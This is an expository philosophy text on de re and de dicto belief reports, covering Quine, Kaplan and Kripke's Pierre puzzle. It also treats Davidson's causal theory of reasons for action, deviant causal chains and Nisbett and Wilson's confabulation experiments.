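The symbol "(∃x)" means "there is at least one thing x such that", so the first formula means that Ralph believes there are spies, and the second means that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Most people believe that there are spies but do not suspect anyone, so a report of the first kind is true of them and one of the second kind is false. Spanish marks a similar difference in the mood of the verb. A man looking for a particular dog that talks uses the indicative "habla", while one who would accept any talking dog uses the subjunctive "hable".

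Philosophers call the first reading de dicto, "about what is said", and the second de re, "about the thing". A de dicto report gives the content as the believer would put it. A de re report says of a particular thing that the believer thinks something about it. (The terms have other uses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates three, one of them metaphysical.)

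The second formula is harder to make sense of than it looks. Its "x" is inside the embedded clause, but the "(∃x)" that governs it is outside. A variable just stands for a thing and doesn't show how anyone thinks of it. But whether the astronomer believed that Venus was visible in the evening seemed to depend on how he was thinking of Venus.

### Ralph and Ortcutt

Quine illustrated the difficulty with a story. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances, and believes that this man is a spy. Ralph also slightly knows a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He believes that this man is not a spy. Ralph does not realize that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Is there someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy?

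If there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, it must be Ortcutt. But Ralph will sincerely say, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy", so we would have to say that he believes what he denies. We could avoid this by treating the embedded clauses as opaque. Then it can be true both that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and that he does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy. But then neither report relates Ralph to Ortcutt or to any other man, so we can no longer say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. That seems wrong, because Ralph could point him out in the street.

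Quine's solution was to use two forms of report. The ordinary form relates a believer to what the whole embedded clause expresses, and it is opaque throughout. The new form relates a believer, a property and a thing:

Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt.

Here "Ortcutt" is outside the part that gives the content of the belief, so any other name for the same man would work equally well. We can also replace it with a variable and write "(∃x)(Ralph believes being a spy of x)", which expresses the intended meaning of the troublesome formula. Quine admitted that the wording was barbarous and did not want anyone to talk this way.

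Quine also thought that we could generally pass from the first form to the second. From "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" we may infer "Ralph believes being a spy of the man in the brown hat", and therefore of Ortcutt. Quine called this step exportation, because it moves a description out of the opaque clause. The same step, applied to Ralph's belief about the man at the beach, shows that Ralph also believes not being a spy of Ortcutt. Quine accepted both results and denied that they make Ralph illogical. Ralph would be illogical if he believed being both a spy and not a spy of Ortcutt, but this does not follow from his having two separate beliefs that he does not know are about the same man.

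### The shortest spy

Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, showed that exportation makes de re belief far too easy to come by. Suppose that Ralph suspects nobody, but believes that there are spies and that they differ in height:

1. Ralph believes that one of the spies is the shortest.
2. So Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. There is in fact exactly one shortest spy.
4. By exportation, Ralph believes being a spy of the shortest spy.
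5. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

If Ralph really believed somebody in particular to be a spy, the F.B.I. ought to be interested, but he has no information to give them. The argument also doesn't need his odd views about height. Two people cannot be born at exactly the same time and place, so we could order all spies by when and where they were born and use "the first spy in the order" instead. Almost anyone who believes that there are spies would then count as believing somebody in particular to be one. Hintikka and R. C. Sleigh also argued that exportation destroys the distinction Quine wanted to draw, and Quine gave up the rule.

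Kaplan kept the idea behind it but looked for a condition on when the step is allowed. He began with a simple definition of de re belief. Let α be any name, where names include descriptions. Then Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy if there is some α that denotes Ortcutt and Ralph believes "α is a spy". This definition allows the shortest spy, because "the shortest spy" denotes whoever fits the description, and Ralph does not have to have had anything to do with him. Kaplan therefore replaced denoting with a relation that involves the believer. A name represents a thing to Ralph if and only if it meets three requirements:

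- The name denotes the thing.
- For Ralph, it is a name *of* the thing, meaning that the thing played a significant part in how he came to have the name.
- The name is sufficiently vivid, meaning that it gives Ralph a detailed enough conception of the thing.

Kaplan explained the difference between denoting a thing and being a name of it by comparing names with pictures. A photograph is of whoever was in front of the camera, even if it looks more like someone else. Kaplan mentioned a picture of himself that looked like the television host Steve Allen. A police artist's drawing based on witnesses' descriptions is of the criminal, even if it looks nothing like him. A drawing of Santa Claus based on a poem is not of anyone, even if many people dress up to match it. "The shortest spy" is like the drawing of Santa Claus, except that someone happens to match the description. Ralph put the description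 together from his general opinions about spies, and the shortest spy had no part in this.

The requirement of vividness deals with a different kind of case. Sherlock Holmes examines a body and concludes that there has been a murder. His description "the murderer" denotes the murderer and is also a name of the murderer for Holmes, since the murderer caused what Holmes is looking at. But we would not yet say that there is a person whom Holmes believes to be the murderer, because that report would lead us to expect an arrest. As the evidence accumulates, Holmes's conception of the murderer may become detailed enough for the report to be true. Kaplan did not say exactly when this happens, and he allowed that it depends partly on our interests. He did not require that Holmes be able to recognize the man, have seen him, or know where to find him, since a scholar may be better acquainted with Julius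 Caesar than with his neighbour, and parents often do not know where their children are.

On Kaplan's final definition, "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" becomes:

(∃α)(α represents Ortcutt to Ralph, and Ralph believes "α is a spy").

This formula mentions the name, which Quine's three-place form leaves out. Kaplan argued that the omission matters if Ralph begins to doubt his view of the man at the beach and no longer has an opinion about whether that man is a spy. "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy" can then mean two things. It may mean that some name represents Ortcutt to Ralph but Ralph does not believe "α is a spy" for that name, which is true because of the man at the beach. Or it may mean that Ralph does not believe "α is a spy" for any name that represents Ortcutt to him. This second reading, the only one Quine's form can express, is false because of the man in the brown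 hat.

Moving from a de dicto report to a de re report therefore requires knowing how Ralph is connected to Ortcutt, which the de dicto report does not tell us. Burge (1977) remarks in *Kaplan, Quine, and Suspended Belief* that exportation is valid by logical form alone only when it starts from a report that is already de re.

A later objection to Kaplan is that no single standard works for every conversation. Suppose a detective who is following the man in the brown hat asks whether Ralph believes him to be a spy. The answer is yes. If a committee considering Ortcutt for treasurer asks the same question about the pillar of the community, the natural answer is no. Kaplan's definition makes "yes" true both times if both names are vivid enough, because it requires only one suitable name. Aloni argues that the truth of such a report depends on the way of identifying people that is in use when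 someone makes it. Kaplan could reply that "yes" would be true but misleading in front of the committee. Aloni's view fits better with what people say, but it means that we cannot tell whether a de re report is true from its words alone, without knowing which way of identifying people the speaker has in mind. She grants that the idea is not new and has its own problems, which she tries to solve with a more exact formal account.

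### Pierre

According to the de dicto reports, Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and that the man seen at the beach is not, and these beliefs are not contradictory. In *A Puzzle about Belief*, Kripke (1979) described a man to whom even de dicto reports seem to attribute contradictory beliefs.

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears good things about a city called Londres and concludes, "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, where he learns English from the people around him, without translating from French. He learns that his new city is called "London" and decides that London is not pretty. He does not realize that it is the city he heard about in France, and he has not changed his mind about Londres. Does Pierre believe that London is pretty?

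Kripke used two principles that people routinely rely on when they report beliefs. Under the weaker of his two versions of the disquotational principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to "p" after reflection believes that p. The name refers to removing the quotation marks around the sentence. "Sincerely" rules out lies and acting, "after reflection" rules out slips of the tongue, and a normal speaker uses the words as other people do. A similar principle holds for French. Under the translation principle, as *Kripke's puzzle about belief* states it, if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any translation of it into another language does too.

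We can now reason as follows:

1. Pierre sincerely assents, after reflection, to "Londres est jolie".
2. By the disquotational principle for French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the translation principle, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.
4. Pierre sincerely assents, after reflection, to "London is not pretty".
5. By the disquotational principle for English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

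According to steps 3 and 5, Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But like the astronomer, he has made no logical mistake and only lacks a geographical fact.

A stronger disquotational principle leads to a worse result. Under this principle, a normal speaker who is not keeping his opinions to himself assents to "p" after reflection if and only if he believes that p. Pierre refuses to assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But we have already shown that he does. We have therefore contradicted ourselves, even though we know that Londres is London.

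The argument does not use the rule that names for the same thing are interchangeable. Translating "Londres" as "London" might seem to rely on that rule, so Kripke gave a second example without translation. Peter learns that there was a famous pianist called Paderewski, and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears about a Polish politician called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical and assumes that this is a different man with the same name, so he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact, Paderewski was both a pianist and prime minister of Poland. Here the disquotational principle alone leads to contradictory beliefs. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, concludes that translation is irrelevant to the puzzle.

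Kripke wanted to use these cases to defend the direct-reference view of names against the objection about the astronomer's contradictory beliefs. We get the same absurdity about Pierre and Peter without exchanging any names, so the exchange may not be the cause. This weakens the objection but gives no positive reason to accept the direct-reference view. Salmon, who accepts the view, notes that Kripke did not, though people often think he did. Kripke's main claim was only that the puzzle is real and that any account of belief has to deal with it.

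### What the replies give up

A theory like Salmon's implies that Pierre both believes that London is pretty and believes that it is not. Defenders can add that he believes these things in different ways, as they do for the astronomer. They then have to give up the stronger disquotational principle, because Pierre believes something that he sincerely refuses to say in English. Kripke rejected this answer.

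Followers of Frege can say instead that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre, so step 3 misreports him. But then we can no longer rely on ordinary translation. If Pierre had stayed in France, everyone would have agreed that he believed that London was pretty, and it is odd if the report became false only because he moved and learned English. It is also hard to say what the two senses are. Philosophy News's summary of Kripke points out that a person can attach the same description to two names without realizing that they stand for the same individual. Pierre might know of Londres only that it is a large city on a river, and know the same about London. For Peter's case, Frege's followers must say that a single name in a single language has two senses for one speaker. This may be right, but if so, we cannot tell which sense Peter has in mind just from hearing him use the name.

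They may still have the better account of what the puzzle is about. The philosopher Keith Donnellan thought it was about the nature of belief. Graeme Forbes replied in 1994, in a paper whose abstract The Logic Museum reproduces, that it is only about the trouble other people have in reporting what a confused person believes. Pierre himself does not seem mysterious, since we can describe his whole situation without deciding whether he believes that London is pretty. But we still need to know what to say when someone asks whether he believes it.

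Another reply is that Pierre has neither belief. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that his assent gives us no principled justification for attributing either belief to him. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes much of our ordinary evidence about what people believe. Pierre's neighbours have seen the same streets and say "London is not pretty" as sincerely as he does. If they believe it and he does not, the difference must come from something he once heard in another language. If his assent is not good evidence, we also need a reason to trust theirs, since any of them might be similarly confused about some city.

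Goldstein, in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, accepts the comparison with the neighbours but draws the opposite conclusion from Kripke's. If Pierre is as entitled to his belief as they are to theirs, then they should all have been more careful before forming an opinion. The advice is sensible, but it concerns what Pierre ought to believe, whereas Kripke asked what he does believe, and a belief formed on poor evidence is still a belief. Pierre could also study the architecture of both cities carefully and still not discover that they are the same city.

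Mark Richard's theory, on which the verb "believes" expresses different relations in different conversations, offers another solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how it applies to Pierre. When we say that Pierre believes that London is pretty, we use "London" to represent the thoughts he would express with "Londres". When we say that he does not believe it, we use the same word to represent thoughts he would express with "London". Both reports can therefore be true, but we have to give up the assumption that we can compare them as they stand. This seems reasonable, because someone who knows Pierre's history would not give a plain yes or no when asked whether he believes that London is pretty. She would say that he thinks it is pretty under its French name and ugly under its English one.

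### What to ask besides "Is it true?"

Richard's reply works only for a speaker who knows that Pierre is confused. Somebody who has just met Peter doesn't know that he takes Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician to be two people. Suppose Peter says, "Paderewski is speaking at the town hall tonight, and I'm going." He might expect to hear the pianist talk about Chopin or the politician talk about Poland. He would say this just as sincerely in either case, and his hearer, who knows there is only one Paderewski, has no reason to ask which one he means. To find out, she would need to know where Peter heard about the talk or what he hopes to learn there.

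Pointing at Ortcutt instead of naming him does not always settle whether Ralph believes him to be a spy. Kaplan argued that if we stood Ralph in front of Ortcutt and asked, "Is he a spy?", Ralph would have to compare the man with his memories, and his answer would depend on which memory matched. He might say yes if Ortcutt was wearing the hat and no if they were at the beach. Each answer is more evidence about how Ralph thinks of people, and we need to know what he recognized before we can report his answer as a belief about Ortcutt.

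The same problem affects reports of what people want. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, imagines that Pierre has read a French book mostly about Kensington and an English book mostly about Hackney. The French book makes him want to visit Londres, and the English one makes him want to stay away from London. If he starts saving for a trip to Londres, we can explain this by saying that he wants to visit London. But a friend who hears only this explanation and invites Pierre to London in English will be surprised when he says no.

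## The light switch and the prowler: reasons as causes

Pierre's friend could not predict his answer because her explanation left out how he thinks of London. People also think of their own actions in particular ways, and explanations of action have to allow for this. Suppose a man comes home at night, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. A prowler outside sees the light, so the man has also alerted the prowler that he is home, without knowing anyone is there. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but that was not his reason for alerting the prowler, because he had none.

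The example comes from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). He used it to defend the old view that when we explain an action by giving the person's reason, we name a cause of the action. Many philosophers of the time rejected this view, often under Wittgenstein's influence. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not explain the kneeling by naming its cause. Lepore and Ludwig trace Davidson's interest in the question partly to his doctoral student Dan Bennett, who had spent a year in England with the philosophers of action Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire. Davidson's paper did more than any other to make the causal view dominant again.

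### One action under four descriptions

Davidson held that the man did only one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His flipping the switch and his turning on the light are the same event, so one did not cause the other. That event caused the light to go on. Anscombe had already argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional only "under a description". The man's action was intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler".

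If there was only one action, we seem able to argue as follows:

1. The man's reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light.
2. His flipping of the switch was his alerting of the prowler.
3. Therefore, his reason for alerting the prowler was that he wanted to turn on the light.

This goes wrong in the same way as the argument about Hesperus and Phosphorus. The words after "his reason for" are in an opaque context, so we cannot replace one description of the action with another. The opacity comes from the man's beliefs. He believes that flipping the switch will turn on the light, but he has no belief about what alerting a prowler will do.

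An explanation by reasons implies that the action it explains took place, whereas a belief report does not imply that the belief is true. "His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light" implies that he flipped the switch, but not that the light came on. If the bulb had blown, he would still have flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether a false belief can be part of his reason.

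Jennifer Hornsby agrees with Davidson that there was one action, but she prefers to speak of several things the person did, such as flip the switch and turn on the light, rather than several descriptions of that action. Davidson worried about cases in which the result comes much later. If a poisoner's victim dies a week after drinking the poison, and the poisoning was the killing, then the killing seems to have been over before anyone died. Davidson proposed a solution in 1969 and replaced it with another in 1985. His account of reasons does not depend much on how we settle these questions, since someone who counts four actions can still say that the man had a reason for some of them and not for others.

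### Primary reasons

A reason explains an action by letting us see what the agent saw in it. Davidson argued that this always involves a pro-attitude, his word for any state of being in favour of something, together with a belief. He called the pair a primary reason. A pair R is a primary reason why someone did A, under the description d, only if R consists of:

- a pro-attitude of hers towards actions that have a certain property, and
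- a belief of hers that A, under the description d, has that property.

In the example, the property is turning on the light. The man wants to do something that has this property, and he believes that his action, under the description "flipping the switch", has it. He has no such belief about his action under the description "alerting the prowler", so this desire and belief are not a reason for alerting the prowler. His reason for illuminating the room must be a different pair, such as wanting to see where he is going and believing that he will if he illuminates the room.

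The man's want is not for any particular action. He flipped the switch at an exact moment and with a particular finger, but he would have been just as satisfied if he had used another finger or done it a second later. Likewise, the person who wants a sloop has no particular boat in mind. This is why he can want to turn on the light without ever doing so, and why saying that he wanted to is informative when we explain why he did.

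Pro-attitudes include moral convictions, lifelong tastes and passing fancies. Someone can have a pro-attitude toward an action without thinking the action is worth doing. Davidson imagined a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, but who does not think it a good idea even when he gives in.

People rarely state both halves of a primary reason. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing does not need to add that she wants to stop it. Other explanations give only the kind of reason. If we hear that someone poisoned a rival out of jealousy, we can infer that he wanted something jealous people typically want, such as to harm the rival, and believed that the poison would achieve it. Even when we know someone's intention, we may not know the pro-attitude behind it. James may go to church with the intention of pleasing his mother because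 he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it is his duty.

### The argument from "because"

A primary reason shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. Davidson's opponents thought that this was enough to explain the action. He replied that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, "he exercised, and he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it" could be true of a man who exercised only because he liked the company at the gym.

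Suppose the man at the switch has promised to let his neighbour know when he gets home, and the neighbour can see his window. He wants to keep the promise and believes that turning on the light will do it. He also wants to see where he is going. Both reasons favour flipping the switch, but he flips it only in order to see. Both primary reasons satisfy Davidson's condition, so something else must distinguish the one he acted on. Davidson's answer was that only the reason the man acted on caused the action, so he added a second condition, that a primary reason for an action is its cause.

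Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that this is an argument from the lack of a good alternative. Its strength depends on how well people who deny that reasons are causes can explain the "because".

The alternative Davidson discussed at most length was that a reason explains an action by placing it in a larger pattern. A. I. Melden described a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn that he was signalling, we see the movement as part of driving by the rules of the road. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action. But suppose the driver is approaching a turn, knows he should signal, and raises his arm to wave to a friend. The circumstances fit the pattern of signalling, but they do not explain why he raised his arm. If we say instead that the pattern is that of someone acting for a reason, we assume the relation we wanted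 to explain.

Anscombe's account starts from the question "Why are you doing that?", asked in the sense that calls for a reason. The agent's answers reveal an order of means and ends in the action. The man is flipping the switch to turn on the light, and turning on the light to see. On this view, we can identify the reason he acted on from the answer he would give, without looking for a cause. But he might give a wrong answer, perhaps because he would like to think that he remembered his promise, and Anscombe's followers then need to explain what makes it wrong.

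The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a different account in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), where he held that we explain an action by a practical inference. A person intends to bring something about and thinks he cannot do so unless he does a certain thing, so he sets himself to do it. Von Wright argued that we cannot establish that someone has the intention and the belief without relying on how we understand his behaviour, and that we cannot establish how to understand his behaviour without relying on what he intends and believes. We should be able to establish a cause and its effect separately, so he concluded that the two are not related as cause and effect. Margolis (1991), in *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, sides with von Wright and calls Davidson's theory untenable. But if the man at the switch intends to see and also intends to keep his promise,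 and thinks he must turn on the light for each, there are two good practical inferences to the same action, and von Wright still has to say which of them explains what the man did.

George Wilson (1989) and Scott Sehon (2005) later answered Davidson's challenge more directly, by appealing to the goal at which the agent directed his behaviour. The man flipped the switch in order to see the furniture, not to inform his neighbour. They take "in order to" as basic and deny that we can analyse it in terms of causes. A causalist will complain that this only restates the difference. Sehon can say more by asking what the man would have done in other circumstances. If he would have flipped the switch with the neighbour away, but not if the moon had already lit the room, we make best sense of him by supposing that he was trying to see. The causalist accepts all of this but adds that something about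 the man must explain why he would have behaved in these ways, and that the obvious explanation is that it causes his behaviour.

Alfred Mele offered another objection. A man is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat when Martians take control of his body and move it up the ladder exactly as he had planned. The movements serve his goal, but he does not seem to be climbing. Sehon replied that this depends on what else the Martians would have done. If they might have moved him differently on a whim, his behaviour was not directed at his goal, but it is less clear that he was not climbing if they would have done whatever he had planned.

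Carl Ginet (1990) instead relied on an intention about the particular action. As the man flips the switch, he remembers that he wants to see, and he intends this very flipping to help him see. Ginet thought this was enough for the man to be acting in order to see, whether or not the want caused anything. Mele replied by imagining two such intentions, one of which has no influence on the movement. Suppose the man also intends his flipping of the switch to keep his promise, but a fault in his brain prevents this intention from affecting what his hand does. Most causalists find it obvious that he did not flip the switch in order to keep his promise. Ginet can say that he did, since he acted with that intention.

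These theories show that Davidson was too quick to think that only causation could explain the "because". But each relies on an idea, such as directing behaviour or intending something of an action, that is about as hard to understand as acting for a reason. The causal theory has the advantage of using a relation we already need to explain why bridges collapse and plates break.

### Are reasons too closely tied to actions?

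Melden and others argued against the causal view without relying on an alternative to it. They held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Wanting to turn on the light, they argued, is not logically distinct from turning it on, because we can hardly say what the want is without mentioning the action. They concluded that the want cannot cause the action.

Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causes and effects are events. Suppose a spark caused a fire. If the fire had exactly one cause, it follows logically that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true. The spark is still a cause when we describe it this way. Besides, "he wanted to turn on the light" does not imply that he flipped the switch.

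Some opponents thought that wanting something just means being disposed to do whatever one thinks will achieve it. If so, a want would explain an action much as solubility explains why a sugar cube dissolved when someone put it in water. Even that explanation is not empty, because we cannot infer that the cube is soluble merely from the fact that putting it in water made it dissolve. But Davidson thought that wants explain more. We define solubility by a single test, whereas a want also affects feelings and actions that it is not a reason for. Someone who wants a letter to arrive may feel disappointed at an empty mailbox and snap at the postman.

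Another objection was that wants and beliefs are states, and only events can be causes. Davidson pointed out that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also have set off the collapse, such as a truck driving onto the bridge. With an action, that event may be the agent noticing something. Melden had challenged causalists to find a mental event that occurs whenever a driver signals. Davidson answered that the driver notices his turn coming up, and that this need not feel like anything in particular. He admitted that no single kind of event precedes every intentional raising of an arm, but the same is true of bridge collapses.

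Melden also worried that if desires cause our movements, we are helpless victims of what goes on inside us. Davidson thought this worry came from assuming that every cause has someone behind it. But when the man at the switch turns on the light because he wishes to see, his own wish causes the action, and nobody does anything to him.

### Causes without laws about reasons

According to David Hume, if one event causes another, then events similar to the first are always followed by events similar to the second. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré objected that explaining an action by a person's reasons does not imply any such regularity. If a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances.

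Davidson thought that adding details about the threat and the person could not turn "threatened people hand over their wallets" into a law without exceptions. A person usually has several reasons for and against an action, and which of them counts as *the* reason often becomes clear only afterwards. To predict actions, a law would have to account for the relative weight of all these reasons, and we cannot learn those weights from a primary reason.

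Davidson denied that we need such a law. We can know from seeing it that a rock broke a window, even though none of us can state a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Hume's claim may mean that a causal statement implies a law in the same terms as the statement, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. Davidson accepted the weaker claim. On his rough analysis, one event caused another if and only if the two events have descriptions under which the causal statement follows from a true causal law.

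Davidson gives the example of a hurricane that causes a catastrophe. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports the hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe on page 13. Then the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Looking for a law connecting hurricanes with catastrophes is only slightly more sensible, since the precise laws will concern such things as air pressure. Similarly, the laws that cover a man's wanting to turn on the light and his flipping the switch may be neurological or physical.

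We can now see how an opaque report can name a real cause. Compare these two statements:

- The man's wanting to turn on the light caused his flipping of the switch.
- The man's reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light.

The first statement stays true if we replace "his flipping of the switch" with "his alerting of the prowler", because the want caused that event however we describe it. The same replacement makes the second statement false, because a reason has to favour the action under the description we give. The explanation by reasons therefore includes everything in the causal statement and adds what the man saw in his action.

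In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson developed this into a theory of how minds relate to bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out its three principles: some mental events cause or are caused by physical events; events related as cause and effect fall under strict laws; and no strict laws connect mental events, described as mental, with physical ones. The principles are consistent, despite appearances, because the law may cover the events under other descriptions. Suppose a woman's wish to read Tolstoy causes her to take *War and Peace* from the shelf. Some strict law covers the two events, but it cannot describe the wish as a wish, so the wish must also have a physical description under which the law applies. Every mental event that has physical causes or effects is therefore also a physical event.

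The argument for the third principle is that we attribute attitudes by trying to find people reasonable. If the man says he wants the light on and then switches it off, we suppose that he misread the switch or was joking before we suppose that his wants and beliefs make no sense together. Physicists apply no such standard when they describe particles. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect mental and physical descriptions, because the standards for applying them are so different.

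Many critics think this theory leaves the mental causally inert. In 1984, Ernest Sosa gave the example of a loud gunshot that kills someone. The shot is a noise, and it causes the death, but its loudness makes no difference. If strict laws apply to the man's want only under a physical description, perhaps its being a want to turn on the light made no more difference than the shot's loudness did. Davidson replied in 1993 that events cause other events, but not "as" mental or "as" physical. He added that two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically, so a different want would have been a different physical event and might have had different effects. This shows that mental differences can accompany differences in what happens, but the critics wanted to know whether the mental differences are responsible for them. The objection concerns Davidson's view of laws, which a causalist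 about reasons can reject.

### The climber

A person can meet both of Davidson's conditions without acting for a reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that he could be if he loosened his hold. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His pro-attitude and matching belief caused him to let go, but he did not decide to let go or do it intentionally.

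Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In 1963, Davidson hoped to give sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he gave up after considering the climber example. We can say that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

Speaks describes proposals that treat two kinds of case separately. In one kind, we do one thing by doing another, as the man turns on the light by flipping the switch, and the causes must follow the agent's plan. "Freedom to Act" includes a case of this kind, which Davidson got from Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted to kill him and did cause his death, but not in the way he planned. The proposals cannot require a perfect match between the plan and the causes, because if the gunman had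 aimed at the heart and hit the neck, he would still have killed the victim intentionally.

The climber's case is harder because people do not normally loosen their grip by doing something else first, so there is no plan for events to depart from. One proposal is that the intention must guide the movement as it happens. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his hand wider if the rope catches on his glove, and will grip again if he changes his mind. The nervous climber's hand would do neither. This proposal gives the right result for the climber, but some actions are too quick to guide. Someone can snap her fingers intentionally even though she cannot correct the movement once it has begun.

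Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) proposed instead that the details of the movement must depend on the details of what the agent intends. How far the nervous climber's hand opens depends on how badly he is shaking, not on how far he wanted to open it. A finger snap passes this test because the agent would have snapped more softly if she had intended to. But the movements caused by Mele's Martians pass it too, since the Martians read the man's plan and move his body accordingly. One can exclude causal chains that run through somebody else's decisions, but this looks like a fix for a single case.

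A more modest reply compares action with perception. To see a clock, a person must have an experience that the clock causes in the right way. If a clock fell on her head and made her hallucinate a clock, she would not be seeing it. We leave it to scientists to find out how seeing normally works, and do not conclude that causation is irrelevant to it. Perhaps we can also leave it to neuroscientists to find out the right way for reasons to cause actions. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. It is certainly less well explained than it seemed in 1963. But the climber example does not support the view that reasons are not causes. It shows that causation by a matching want and belief is not enough for acting for a reason, and the example of the man with two reasons for flipping the switch still suggests that it is necessary.

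### Stockings

If reasons are causes, it is puzzling that people usually know their own reasons without looking for evidence, since we need evidence to learn what made a bridge collapse. Davidson answered that knowing what caused something does not always require induction from similar cases. He did not explain how people know their own reasons, but he noted that they can be wrong about them. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. He may believe that he acted on the first motive, because he prefers to think so, when he really acted on the second.

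The best-known evidence that people make such mistakes comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. After each person had chosen, the interviewer asked why. The psychologists had not planned to study position, and found its effect by accident after trying and failing to influence people's choices with smells. The percentages, which Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978, appear in Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*:

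| Position of the stockings | Share of people who chose them |
|---|---|
| Left-most | 12% |
| Second from left | 17% |
| Third from left | 31% |
| Right-most | 40% |

With 52 people, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, so people chose the right-most pair about 3.5 times as often as the left-most. (The ratio in the 1977 paper is "almost four to one".) Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

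Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out why they chose something from general ideas about what makes people choose things, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are right when those ideas happen to fit the case. Philosophers often call the shoppers' answers confabulation. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, a person confabulates if she does not know the answer to a question but gives one anyway, without meaning to deceive.

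The experiment is less clear than people often assume. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that people compared the pairs from left to right. If a shopper keeps the latest pair as her favourite unless it seems worse than the one before, she will tend to end up with the right-most pair, and position will have affected only the order in which she looked. She may then have chosen that pair because she judged it the best. Her judgement would be mistaken, since the stockings were identical, but it would still be the reason she acted on. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A person might be well aware of how she is deciding without knowing what led her to decide that way.

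Position was never a candidate for a primary reason, because nobody wanted stockings that had been on the right. If the shoppers took the question to be about what they saw in the pair they chose, they were correct to leave position out. Nisbett and Wilson needed to show that the quality a shopper mentioned played no part in her choice, and the percentages cannot show this. They acknowledged a similar problem, writing that the factors they studied may often have been only part of the cause, and that the people they questioned may have been right to name something else as more important. They also allowed that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

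Later studies disagree about how position affects choice. In 1995, Nicholas Christenfeld found that when a supermarket shelf had four rows of the same product, American shoppers took 71% of items from the middle two rows, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When Nakajima and colleagues repeated the study in Japan, shoppers took 29% of items from the right-most row and 21% from the left-most. According to the Japanese paper, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the preference for the right-most position in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*.

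An earlier Japanese experiment suggests that which hand people use may affect which item they take. Participants took items such as pens and scissors from a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff on one arm. They did not know that the cuff was there to make them reach with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of the items from the right-most row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the left-most. A participant had a reason to take a pair of scissors, but she probably had no reason to take that pair rather than an identical one beside it. Her want was as general as that of the man at the switch, and any of the pairs would have satisfied it. If someone asks her why she took that one, "no reason" may be the correct answer.

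Other experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's paper give better evidence of mistakes about causes. In one, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both films. Most of those who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His coldness must have affected how they rated his accent. But the students denied this, and those who saw the cold version said their dislike of his accent had made them like him less.

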